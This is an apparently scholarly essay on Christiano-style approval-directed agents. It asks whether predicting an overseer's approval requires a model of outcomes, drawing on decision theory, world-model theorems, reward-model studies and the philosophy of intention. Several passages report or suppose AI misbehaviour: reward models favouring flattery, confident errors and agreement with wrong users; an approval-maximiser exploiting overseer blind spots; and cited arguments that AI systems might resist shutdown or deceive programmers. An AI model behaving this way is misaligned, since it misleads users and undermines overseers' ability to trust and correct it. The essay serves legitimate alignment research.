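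Now suppose Hugh counts the money and rates Arthur by the total. Hugh no longer has to estimate anything, so the choice depends on Arthur's theory rather than his. If Arthur follows evidential theory, it takes one box because it expects 900,000 from doing so. If it follows causal theory, it takes both, because the extra $1,000 raises its rating whatever the closed box contains.

Oesterheld proves this with the law of total expectation. He assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, as Christiano does in the diamond example, and that the overseer rates by expected utility, which is the strict form of step 1 of the objection. Under these assumptions, an approval-directed agent trained on foresight approval adopts Hugh's view of how actions are connected to results, while one trained on hindsight approval relies on its own view.

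If Hugh follows causal theory and rates only the action, he has to give a rating he believes is inaccurate to get the choice he wants. He agrees that somebody who took one box is probably a millionaire, so he estimates the outcome at 900,000. But giving that rating would teach Arthur to take one box, which Hugh considers a mistake.

Oesterheld advises designers who want to leave such judgements to the overseer to have him rate actions before he observes anything new about the world, though less accurate ratings may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, the designers need to make the two theories agree. Oesterheld cites a comment in which Christiano treats it as crucial that the overseer looks only at the action. On that reading, the original proposal rules out true hindsight, even though the 2014 post lists hindsight among the resources Hugh might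 have.

The analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it doesn't settle which theory trained systems follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld, have a partial answer for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how much reward to expect from each action. They proved that such a program can't settle on a policy unless every action it takes is the best one given that policy. When the reward is the money, always taking one box fails this condition, because the closed box would usually be full and taking both would earn $1,000 more. Taking one box meets the condition when the reward is a rating of the action alone by a Hugh who follows evidential theory.

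### Is the weaker party the limit?

Christiano claims that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. This clearly holds for quick ratings in chess, where Arthur gets no credit for a queen sacrifice if Hugh can't see its point. But the limit depends on which of Hugh's ratings Arthur predicts. It rises if Hugh considers the move carefully before rating it. If Hugh rates the move after seeing how the game turned out, his ability hardly limits Arthur, because he can recognise checkmate even if he could never have found it. Hindsight ratings have their own risks, which researchers have begun to measure by training systems on ratings made with and without hindsight.

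If Hugh knows more than Arthur, Arthur can't benefit from that extra knowledge just by predicting Hugh. Even when Hugh has looked inside the boxes, Arthur still finds the diamond only 70% of the time, because his prediction of Hugh's rating uses only what Arthur already knows. To do better, Arthur would have to ask Hugh, and Christiano recommends that Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high.

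*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the value of asking a human when the human and an AI assistant may each know things the other doesn't. The assistant can act, shut itself off, or wait for the human to decide. The paper proves that if one party knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. Otherwise, having the human approve every action may not be best.

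In their example, the assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the human says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

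An assistant that only predicted the human's approval and never asked would average 0.5 on the same payoffs. That is also the best it could do without the human, so predicting approval does no better here than the weaker party. The pair can beat the weaker party if the assistant asks, and can beat both parties if it asks selectively.

The claim also sets only an upper limit on results. *Approval directed agents* states that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that some of Arthur's intelligence is wasted. But it also warns that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that he rates highly because he doesn't understand them. Suppose that, of a thousand possible plans, one is harmful but would get Hugh's top rating. Working alone, Hugh considers ten plans and has a 1% chance of coming across the harmful one. Arthur considers all thousand and picks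 it, so Hugh would have done better without Arthur's help.

Christiano proposes that approval also govern Arthur's internal steps, so that Arthur never looks for Hugh's mistakes. The other answer is to tell Hugh what Arthur knows about each plan, so that Hugh stops overrating the harmful one. To predict how Hugh would rate the plans with that information, Arthur has to forecast what they would actually do.

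## Can approval be predicted accurately without an outcome model?

According to steps 2 and 3 of the objection, an accurate approval predictor must reproduce Hugh's ratings, and so must contain information about the outcomes of actions. The amount depends on how much the ratings vary. A rating is a single number and a forecast is a list of probabilities, so many different forecasts produce the same rating.

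### How much of a forecast a rating reveals

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose Hugh rates strictly by expected results, and Arthur proposes moving the old financial records to a cheap storage service. When the tax inspector asks for the records, the service may deliver them on time, which Hugh values at 1, deliver them late, which he values at 0.6, or turn out to have lost them, which he values at 0. If these results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, Hugh's rating is

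V = p₁ + 0.6 p₂.

An overseer might give an approval score of 0.6 both to an action that is certain to cause a delay and to one with a 60% chance of prompt delivery and a 40% chance of losing records. A predictor that outputs 0.6 is correct in both cases, but its output doesn't show whether the records are at risk.

Now suppose the firm's accountant rates the same proposal. She makes the same forecast as Hugh but minds delays more, and values a late delivery at only 0.2. If Hugh's rating is 0.6 and hers is 0.4, then

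p₁ + 0.6 p₂ = 0.6

p₁ + 0.2 p₂ = 0.4

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

Subtracting the accountant's equation from Hugh's gives 0.4 p₂ = 0.2, so p₂ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.3 and p₃ is 0.2. Anyone who knows what Hugh and the accountant value can calculate the whole forecast from their ratings, so a predictor that reproduces both ratings contains the forecast in some form.

The same method works for any number of outcomes. With k outcomes there are k − 1 unknown probabilities, because they must add up to 1. The ratings of k − 1 overseers determine all of them, provided no overseer's values are a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. An accountant who halved all of Hugh's values would therefore add nothing. One who valued a late delivery at 0.5 would add some information, but the two ratings would differ by only 0.1 p₂, so an error of 0.02 in either rating would move the estimate of p₂ by 0.2.

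When only two outcomes matter, one overseer's predicted rating is enough to recover the forecast. In the diamond example, Hugh's predicted rating of 0.7 for taking box A equals the probability that the diamond is there. The different overseers can also be one person whose priorities change. Hugh may fear the inspection in the spring and need the disk space in the autumn. A predictor that has to be right about him under many such priorities needs as much of the forecast as one that serves many overseers.

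The method assumes that the overseers share a forecast and that whoever does the algebra knows their values. If Hugh also dislikes the act itself, as people often do, they must first remove the effect of that dislike from his rating.

So step 3 is too strong for one overseer with fixed values. The predictor must track whatever changes the weighted sum. For example, if the tax office gets copies of the records, the predicted rating for deleting them must rise. But the predictor doesn't need to contain enough information to work out what will happen.

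### Models that are right only where value depends on them

Reinforcement learning researchers reached a similar conclusion about programs that plan. These programs often learn a model of their environment by training it to predict the next state as accurately as possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that this wastes a limited program's capacity, because the model only has to be right where the planning depends on it.

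They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if swapping one model for the other never changes the quantity

E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ].

A policy chooses an action a in state s, which leads to an immediate reward r and a next state s′. The function v scores s′, and γ discounts the future. The program uses the average of r + γv(s′) to update its estimate of how good s is. Two models that predict different next states are interchangeable if the differences never change the average score.

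Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true model is left. Adding a mixture of value functions already in the set changes nothing, as with the accountant's halved values. Counting as in the storage example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free probabilities, and each new independent valuation fixes 40 of them. A planner with one valuation can therefore have a model that is wrong about most of the environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), which builds on this work, describes the resulting models as leaving out whatever is unrelated to the task.

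A value-equivalent model, which only has to produce the same value updates as the real environment, may even beat one that tries to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that when a program can represent only a limited range of models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even if another model in the range is.

If Arthur's predictor has limited capacity and only has to predict the approval of one Hugh whose values stay fixed, it makes sense for it to leave out most of what will happen. This becomes a problem when Hugh's values change. If the predictor treats a guaranteed delay and a gamble on losing the records as the same outcome because Hugh was indifferent between them, it can't distinguish them once he starts to care.

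### Agents that can pursue many goals

Step 3 is better supported for systems that must serve many purposes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers didn't build one in.

The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, and a world model has to get these probabilities right. The agent is given a goal and chooses its actions based on it. A simple goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be combined into sequences or alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in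 a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The only assumption about the agent is that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. The theorem then guarantees that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability with an error of at most

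√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent always performs optimally, and at most 0.1 if its failure rate δ is one half. For any δ below 1, the bound keeps shrinking as the goals get deeper.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a file sent by a certain route arrives. They have the agent press one of two buttons and then send the file 20 times. If it presses the left button, its goal is for at most k copies to arrive, and if it presses the right, more than k. The agent controls only which button it presses, so a competent agent presses the one whose goal is more likely to be met.

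If the true probability is 0.3, at least one arrival is almost certain, so the agent presses right when k is 0. The chance of at most 5 arrivals is 0.42 and the chance of at most 6 is 0.61, so an optimal agent switches to the left button when k reaches 6. The estimate is (6 − ½)/20, or 0.275. More repetitions give a finer estimate, and the method doesn't require looking inside the agent.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1% and goals of depth 101, the error can be as large as 1.4 percentage points, even for an optimal agent. Such an agent could treat Christiano's bridge as perfectly safe without violating the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success may never learn some unlikely transitions. This matters for approval because overseers often rate an action low because it could cause an unlikely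 disaster.

The researchers also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the researchers then queried them with increasingly long goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and the shortest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and long goals. For the least experienced agents, longer goals only reduced the error to 0.155, presumably because these agents knew little about their environment.

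The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But the agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment is a good test of whether a model known to exist can be recovered from behaviour alone. It does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one, and the evidence for that claim is the proof.

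### Goals that end at the next step

Richens and colleagues proved a contrasting theorem about agents that optimize only for immediate results. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states right after your next action", its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Any list of choices, one for each starting state and set of target states, is therefore optimal there. But the probability of any particular transition can be anything from 0 to 1, so no one can infer it from the choices.

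This result is narrower than it sounds, because the choices still carry some information about outcomes. They show that the chosen action is at least as likely to hit the target as any alternative, but not how likely it is to do so.

Nayebi (2026) finds the same exception by a different method in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He treats each pair of alternatives as a bet and assumes only that the agent does well on average, not on every goal. An agent whose chance of winning is 5% below the best possible can back the wrong side at most about 6% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10, but about 27% of the time when they are 55 to 45. A competent agent must therefore know which results are much more likely than others, but it can be imprecise about close calls. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations its tasks never test.

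The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. If the agent randomises, his version requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two buttons at random and reveal nothing. He also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. This is a far smaller set of goals than the original theorem used, and the error shrinks roughly as log n / n.

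In Cifuentes's extension to agents that see only part of their environment, a competent agent must know the hidden probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. He explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without ever being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know the probabilities. Overseers who rate only what they can see set goals of this second kind, as the evaluators did when they praised the robot hand for seeming to hold the ball.

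### What carries over to an approval predictor

These theorems are about behaviour, so they can apply to an approval-directed agent even though none of them is about approval. Suppose Hugh gives Arthur many long-range tasks, and for each one the action with the highest predicted rating is nearly the best one for the task. Arthur then meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues' main theorem, even though Arthur chooses actions by predicting ratings. Picking the highest rating adds no knowledge of the world, so any such knowledge reflected in Arthur's choices must already be in the predictor.

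The theorem about immediate goals doesn't exempt Arthur from needing an outcome model, even though each action earns one rating and nothing later counts towards it. The theorem's immediate goals are those settled by the very next state, and Hugh's rating of the deletion in January depends on an inspection in the spring. As long as Hugh looks that far ahead, Arthur's choices have to serve goals that extend as far. The ratings behind those choices may reveal even more, provided that Hugh rates each action by the value of its outcome and not on the best-action scale.

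The main theorem does not cover an Arthur with one Hugh, a few recurring tasks and no surprises. This case is like the storage example with a single valuation, and a rule such as "Hugh rejects the deletion of financial records" may be accurate enough for years. Step 3 does not follow from step 2 here, because the predictor reproduces the ratings while forecasting little about outcomes.

A small set of tasks can be enough to require a model. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only n of the many possible goals for each probability, and they expect other small sets of tasks to work as well. But the tasks in the proof are unlike ordinary requests, such as sending a file 20 times and making sure that at most six copies arrive. It is an open question whether the tasks people actually set are varied enough to determine a model, and the answer probably differs between parts of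 the world. For example, Hugh's requests may require Arthur to know a lot about tax offices but almost nothing about rivers.

A predictor needs more than a list of past ratings to stay accurate when circumstances change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that keeps doing well across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. For Arthur's top-rated actions to stay good after the tax office changes how it handles missing records, the predictor needs a model of what causes what.

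The main theorem of Richens and colleagues measures an agent's competence against the real environment, so the method recovers the real probabilities. In a variant, they assume instead that the agent does well by the standards of its own beliefs, and the same method recovers those beliefs. By analogy, the model extracted from a faithful predictor of Hugh's foresight ratings should be Hugh's own, including its mistakes.

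The theorem shows only that the information is present. A table like Shah's for noughts and crosses, but with the best action for every goal and every history, would never plan, yet anyone could use the two-button test to recover all the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The theorem doesn't address whether a practical predictor, which is far too small to be a table, would have to plan to get its answers.

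### What the approval predictors now in use rely on

Developers already train approval predictors, called reward models, on a large scale, usually from raters' comparisons of chatbot answers. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and developers then train chatbots to give answers that score highly. Studies of reward models are the closest we have to a direct test of what information an approval predictor needs in practice.

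Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. To measure the effect of length, they used school mathematics questions and compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. A model that scored answers on their mathematics would rank the correct answer higher equally often in both versions. The oldest model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, favoured the concise version and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

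Expressions of doubt had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase admitting uncertainty before the correct answers, the models' accuracy at identifying them fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones, although a reader who acted on a confident error would probably be worse off.

Agreeing with the user was another shortcut. The researchers selected questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. In these cases the model had the knowledge to rate the answer accurately, but a cue in the prompt overrode it.

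Style also affects approval. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the reward models and AI judges tested preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases the paper covers, their preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

Removing shortcuts one at a time is difficult. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that length, agreement and confidence are all partly correlated with quality and with one another, so correcting for one pushes the model towards the others. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length, hesitation and answer position by deleting a single direction from the model's internal representation, and accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with all the corrections together. The same technique failed for agreement because it also stopped the models from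 agreeing with users who were right.

Human raters themselves like long answers and overlook flattery, so a predictor that uses length as a cue may accurately predict hasty approval. To that extent, the shortcuts are evidence against step 3, because the predictor gets ratings right without forecasting what an answer will do for its reader. But a predictor that disagrees with the human majority in four cases out of ten is not accurate, so its errors are not evidence about what accuracy requires. The models that Fein and colleagues tested also had at most about 8 billion parameters, and a larger predictor might depend less on such cues.

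Unfamiliar cases are a better test, since step 3 is most plausible there. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. In another experiment, accuracy dropped by up to 7% on answers written by a different chatbot. Neither change altered the subject matter, so a predictor that understood the purpose of the answers should have lost less accuracy.

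Accuracy can drop more steeply outside language. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a predictor that watches a robot and estimates its progress on a task. When the predictor was trained on opening a drawer and tested on closing one, its accuracy at ranking pairs of moments fell from 93% to 51%, about chance. Most of the drop came from recordings of random movements, where the true progress was almost always zero but the predictor still estimated some. It did much better on recordings of skilled movements.

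*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a predictor that estimates from the record of an AI agent's run whether the run will succeed. It did well on runs by models it had never seen, and better when its training covered more models. On unseen benchmarks, which set different tasks, it did no better than the network it started from, and sometimes worse. So what it had learned about success was specific to the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

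One would expect these failures if accuracy on unfamiliar cases requires an outcome model and today's predictors have at best a patchy one. But they are weak evidence that an outcome model is required, because a predictor can fail on a new task for many reasons, and nobody has shown that successful predictors work by forecasting outcomes.

### Looking for forecasts inside, and adding them

Looking inside reward models hasn't settled the question either. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures how close a prompt and answer lie to clusters inside the network that correspond to qualities such as harmlessness. A question about making a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness cluster. But a network could judge harmlessness by recognising bombs as a forbidden topic, without representing an explosion. For some prompt-answer pairs, none of the known clusters explains the score, and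 how the model produces it remains uncertain.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) comes closer, by changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes. It concludes that reward models favor consistent reasoning and give less weight to whether the reasoning answers the question. A test of outcome modeling would keep the answer fixed and change a fact that determines its consequences. For example, one could tell the predictor that the tax office has copies of all the records and see whether its rating for deleting them goes up.

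Some designers build outcome forecasts into the reward rather than relying on them to emerge. *NORA-1.5* (2025) trains a robot controller with a two-part reward. One part uses a world model to predict the state an action would lead to, then scores that state against the goal. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) surveys several such systems, in which a model built to predict the world is used to score actions. The survey distinguishes scoring a predicted outcome from the stricter test of checking whether that outcome is believable. Without that check, an error in the forecast would carry over into the score.

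Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, consider AI agents that write many candidate programs for a machine-learning task and must choose which to run, when a single run can take hours. To choose, one can have a language model imagine each run and compare the results, or train a predictor to name the winner directly. They proved that imagining the run can never beat the best direct predictor that has the same inputs. The imagined run comes from the task description and the code, which the direct predictor also has, so it contains no new evidence about the real run.

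An imagined run can also mislead. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%. Each run also produces ten log entries unrelated to success, which are positive 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A crude model that fits one overall rate to each program's log estimates 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it picks the worse program every time. The same model fitted only to the success entry picks A. This is a small and rather extreme example of the point about value equivalence.

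In one study, a direct predictor trained on 5,000 pairs of programs picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, while general-purpose language models acting as judges were right in 53% to 62%. The predictor's accuracy was 71.5% on pairs in which neither program had appeared in training, though all the tasks had. Its training labels came from running the programs, not from human ratings, so it predicts observed results.

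The theorem shows that an approval predictor need not simulate anything explicitly, but not that it can do without information about results. The direct predictor got that information from thousands of real runs, compressed into a record of which program won. The theorem also compares the best possible predictors, with no limit on their size. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a limited predictor may get closer to the best answer by reasoning at length. Similarly, Hugh needed hours to see that the queen sacrifice wins, although he could see the whole board from the start.

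How far this supports step 3 depends partly on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation that captures some aspects of an environment in a way that helps prediction or decisions. By that definition, any predictor that raises its rating when the tax office acquires copies would have a world model. Richens and colleagues use a more demanding definition, an estimate of every transition probability with a bounded error. To predict one overseer's approval accurately in unfamiliar cases, a predictor needs a model in Zhu's sense, but it needs one in Richens and colleagues' sense only if the people it serves want enough different things.

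## Does forecasting consequences differ in kind from choosing actions by them?

A defender of approval-directed agents can accept that Arthur's predictor forecasts the results of actions and still reject step 5 of the objection, which concludes that Arthur chooses actions by those results. A system can forecast a result without choosing it, as a weather service does when it predicts a storm. A critic can reply that a system that can predict the results of each of its actions needs very little more to start choosing by them. Both may be right, so it matters what that addition is and how easily someone could make it.

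### What choosing by consequences requires

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines choosing by consequences as forecasting what each action would lead to, having a preference over those outcomes, and selecting the action whose forecast outcome ranks highest. For example, a chess program that searches many moves ahead works out the positions that could follow each move, ranks wins above draws and losses, and plays the move with the best expected result.

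If the game-playing program didn't select moves, it would be analysis software, which shows a player her winning chances after each move and leaves the choice to her. If it also had no preference for winning, it would be more like a life insurer's mortality table.

Arbital notes that when results are uncertain, a coherent agent needs a number for how good each outcome is, not just a ranking, as Christiano's bridge example showed.

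An approval predictor is more like the analysis software than the mortality table. If Hugh rates actions by the results he expects, each rating combines a forecast with his preferences. A predictor that reproduces his ratings for every action open to Arthur has in effect ranked those actions by how good Hugh expects their results to be, and the only step left is to select one. The predictor represents Hugh's preferences as facts about him, much as a biographer can know what her subject enjoyed without enjoying it herself.

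### Behaviour fitted to past results

Some systems act as if they chose actions by forecasting the results, although they have no explicit model of the world and make no explicit forecasts. Arbital calls these systems pseudoconsequentialist, and natural selection is the main example. Saying that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey is roughly right, but natural selection forecasts nothing. It kept the DNA that had already built spiders that reproduced. The difference shows when the environment changes. When people started using birth control, for example, natural selection did not immediately respond.

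A program that learns to play Pong may work the same way, repeating whatever won last time without predicting what will happen if it moves the paddle. A rat that has learned a maze may also work this way.

Arthur could be like the rat. If its developers trained it only on whether earlier clean-ups had ended in trouble, it might learn to spare financial records, and so protect Hugh from the tax inspector, without representing tax inspectors. It would then keep sparing the records even after the tax office had copies of everything. The human counterpart is Cushman's action-based value, the learned dislike of a type of act.

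Training on results in a stable environment can produce behaviour that steers towards results without any forecasting. This pseudoconsequentialism is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system safe by keeping forecasts out of it. According to Arbital, the arguments that lead safety researchers to expect some AI systems to resist shutdown or deceive their programmers require at least pseudoconsequentialism, so they do not always require explicit forecasts. Still, forecasting lets a system find new routes to a result, while a system that only repeats what has worked is limited to routes already tried.

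### The shopper's list and the detective's

An example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both include eggs and the basket contains none, the shopper should fetch some eggs to match his list, while the detective should correct his list to match the basket.

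Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains. The detective has to make the list match the basket, while the shopper has to make the basket match the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Anscombe's related point that a person who fails to do what she intended, without being wrong about the means, makes a mistake in performance, not judgement.

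An approval predictor's output is first a forecast. If it predicts 0.05 for deleting the records and Hugh rates the deletion 0.8, the developers correct the predictor rather than ask Hugh to lower his rating. (A predictor with some influence over Hugh could instead move his rating towards its forecast. Consequence-invariant training is meant to discourage this.) Arthur then uses the same numbers to choose actions. If it ranks ordering storage first, it places the order, and if the order doesn't go through, it tries again without changing the ranking.

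Anscombe also considers someone who thinks "If I do this, this will happen, if that, that" and then acts. She counts this as practical reasoning, the kind that leads to action, only in some cases. On her account, practical reasoning starts from something the person wants, and conditional forecasts don't include this, however accurate they are.

### Knowing what one will do

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person is answering. A player might predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it because she sees some advantage in losing. Either way, she expects to lose. But when she predicts, she is answering whether she will lose, based on evidence that her opponent is better. When she decides, she is answering whether to lose, based on the advantages of losing.

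Hieronymi tests the distinction on an extreme case. A volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip that can control her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her prediction doesn't make her walk. To walk intentionally, she still has to decide to, however much she knows about that decision in advance. The scientists therefore have to make her decide to walk, and when she does, she will act on something that counts in favour of a walk.

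The two can still influence each other, though, and most of the paper argues against philosophers who think they can't. The player might throw the match because she predicts that she would lose anyway and wants to save her strength. A whistleblower may go ahead partly because she is certain that her resolve will hold. Hieronymi also describes a person who accepts her best friend's confident prediction that she will adopt a child, although she has not yet decided to. Her trust in the prediction can grow as she works through her reasons, and she doesn't have to set the prediction aside to decide.

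Hieronymi is writing about people, and her argument doesn't settle the dispute about Arthur. In her account, a person who makes a decision answers a question for reasons they take to favour acting. People could accept this account and still disagree about whether a program that outputs the highest of several numbers does anything like that.

Marušić and Schwenkler bring intention much closer to prediction, arguing in *Intending is Believing* that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do. A student who thinks "I am going to fail this exam" may believe it because she has studied so little, or because she wants to impress somebody by failing. In their view, both are beliefs with the same content but different grounds. The two also respond differently to evidence that a task will be hard. A forecaster should become less confident of success, while a person who intends to succeed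 may try harder.

The philosopher David Velleman goes further and treats practical reasoning as a kind of theoretical reasoning, which aims at true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early view was that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment because the person wants it fulfilled. Michael Bratman objected that a general drive to fulfil one's expectations would also move people to trip over a step because they expect to trip. Paul Grice objected that if deciding meant forming a belief without enough prior evidence, decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

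The dispute is about whether intention is a kind of belief, but none of the examples relies on a difference in what a prediction and an intention are about. Anscombe's two lists can contain the same items, Hieronymi's player can reach the same expectation by either route, and Marušić and Schwenkler's student can hold the same belief on either ground.

### One model, two questions

Work on planning as inference, in machine learning and neuroscience, gives a concrete reason to doubt that forecasting and choosing differ in kind: a system can choose actions with the same probability calculations it uses for forecasting. In *Planning as inference*, Botvinick and Toussaint describe an agent with one internal model, which gives a probability to every combination of actions, outcomes and rewards. The agent can run the model forward to predict what would follow from an imagined action. It can also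 assume that it will receive the reward and work backwards to the actions that make this assumption most plausible.

Suppose a file in Hugh's office is damaged, and Arthur can restore it from a backup or run a repair program. Restoring works 80% of the time and repairing works 20% of the time. In the past, clerks have used each method equally often. Asked what follows from restoring, the model answers that the file will be recovered with probability 0.8. Asked which method a clerk used, given that he recovered the file, it answers by Bayes' rule:

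P(restore | recovered) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The two answers match here only because of the particular numbers used. If the success rates were 0.9 and 0.6, the forecast for restoring would be 0.9 and the backward answer would be 0.6.

The backward question is still about what clerks did. But if Arthur picks its method at random with the probabilities in the answer, it restores the backup 80% of the time and recovers the file 68% of the time, up from 50% for the clerks. Arthur prefers the better method because somebody chose to assume recovery, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

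If Arthur imitates its own successes in turn, the odds in favour of restoring multiply by four each round:

| Rounds of assuming success | Chance that Arthur restores the backup | Chance of recovering the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clerks) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The answer also depends on how often clerks used each method in the past. If they had run the repair program nine times out of ten, the probability of restoring, given success, would be only 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31, because most recovered files would have come from the worse method.

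Some AI systems act this way. A Decision Transformer is a neural network trained on recorded runs of a task, each labeled with the reward it earned. To make it act, a developer specifies a high reward, and the network outputs the actions it predicts would go with that reward. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, groups this method with a common way of training chatbots, in which developers keep the answers that met some standard and train the model to imitate them. If the standard is a positive human rating, the chatbot then acts as it would have acted given that people approved.

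Russo proved that imitating successes in this way never makes performance worse, but that the gain may be tiny. For a single choice, the relative improvement is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. In the file example, that is (0.3 / 0.5)², or 0.36, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 0.68. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Imitating successes raises the overall rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always taking the better action.

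Developers who have graded scores also often count a run as a success if its score reaches a cutoff, and Russo warns that this can pull a system away from its true objective. On the bridge, Hugh scores a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0. With a cutoff of 0.999, the detour never succeeds, so Arthur, who assumes success, crosses every time. With a cutoff of 0.99, the detour always succeeds and the crossing succeeds 99% of the time, so Arthur chooses between them almost at random.

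### When the predictor's choices are worse than its predictions

A model that predicts perfectly can still choose actions badly. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks next. Every other sequence loses, so the best opening is a diamond.

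Now suppose we train a predictor on players who pick at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a wrong card later. Among the winners, one third opened with a diamond and two thirds with a heart, so a system that imitates the winners usually opens with a heart. Yet if it opened with a diamond, it would always finish correctly. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the rest. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. Using a larger predictor or more data from the same players would not remove it.

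Retraining the system on its own wins improves its play. In the card game, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with a finite number of states, actions and rounds, provided the system starts with some chance of taking every action. They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play against random opponents, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. When it moved first, it averaged 0.57 if the researchers asked for nothing in particular and 0.71 if they asked for a win. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average when asked for a win to 0.83.

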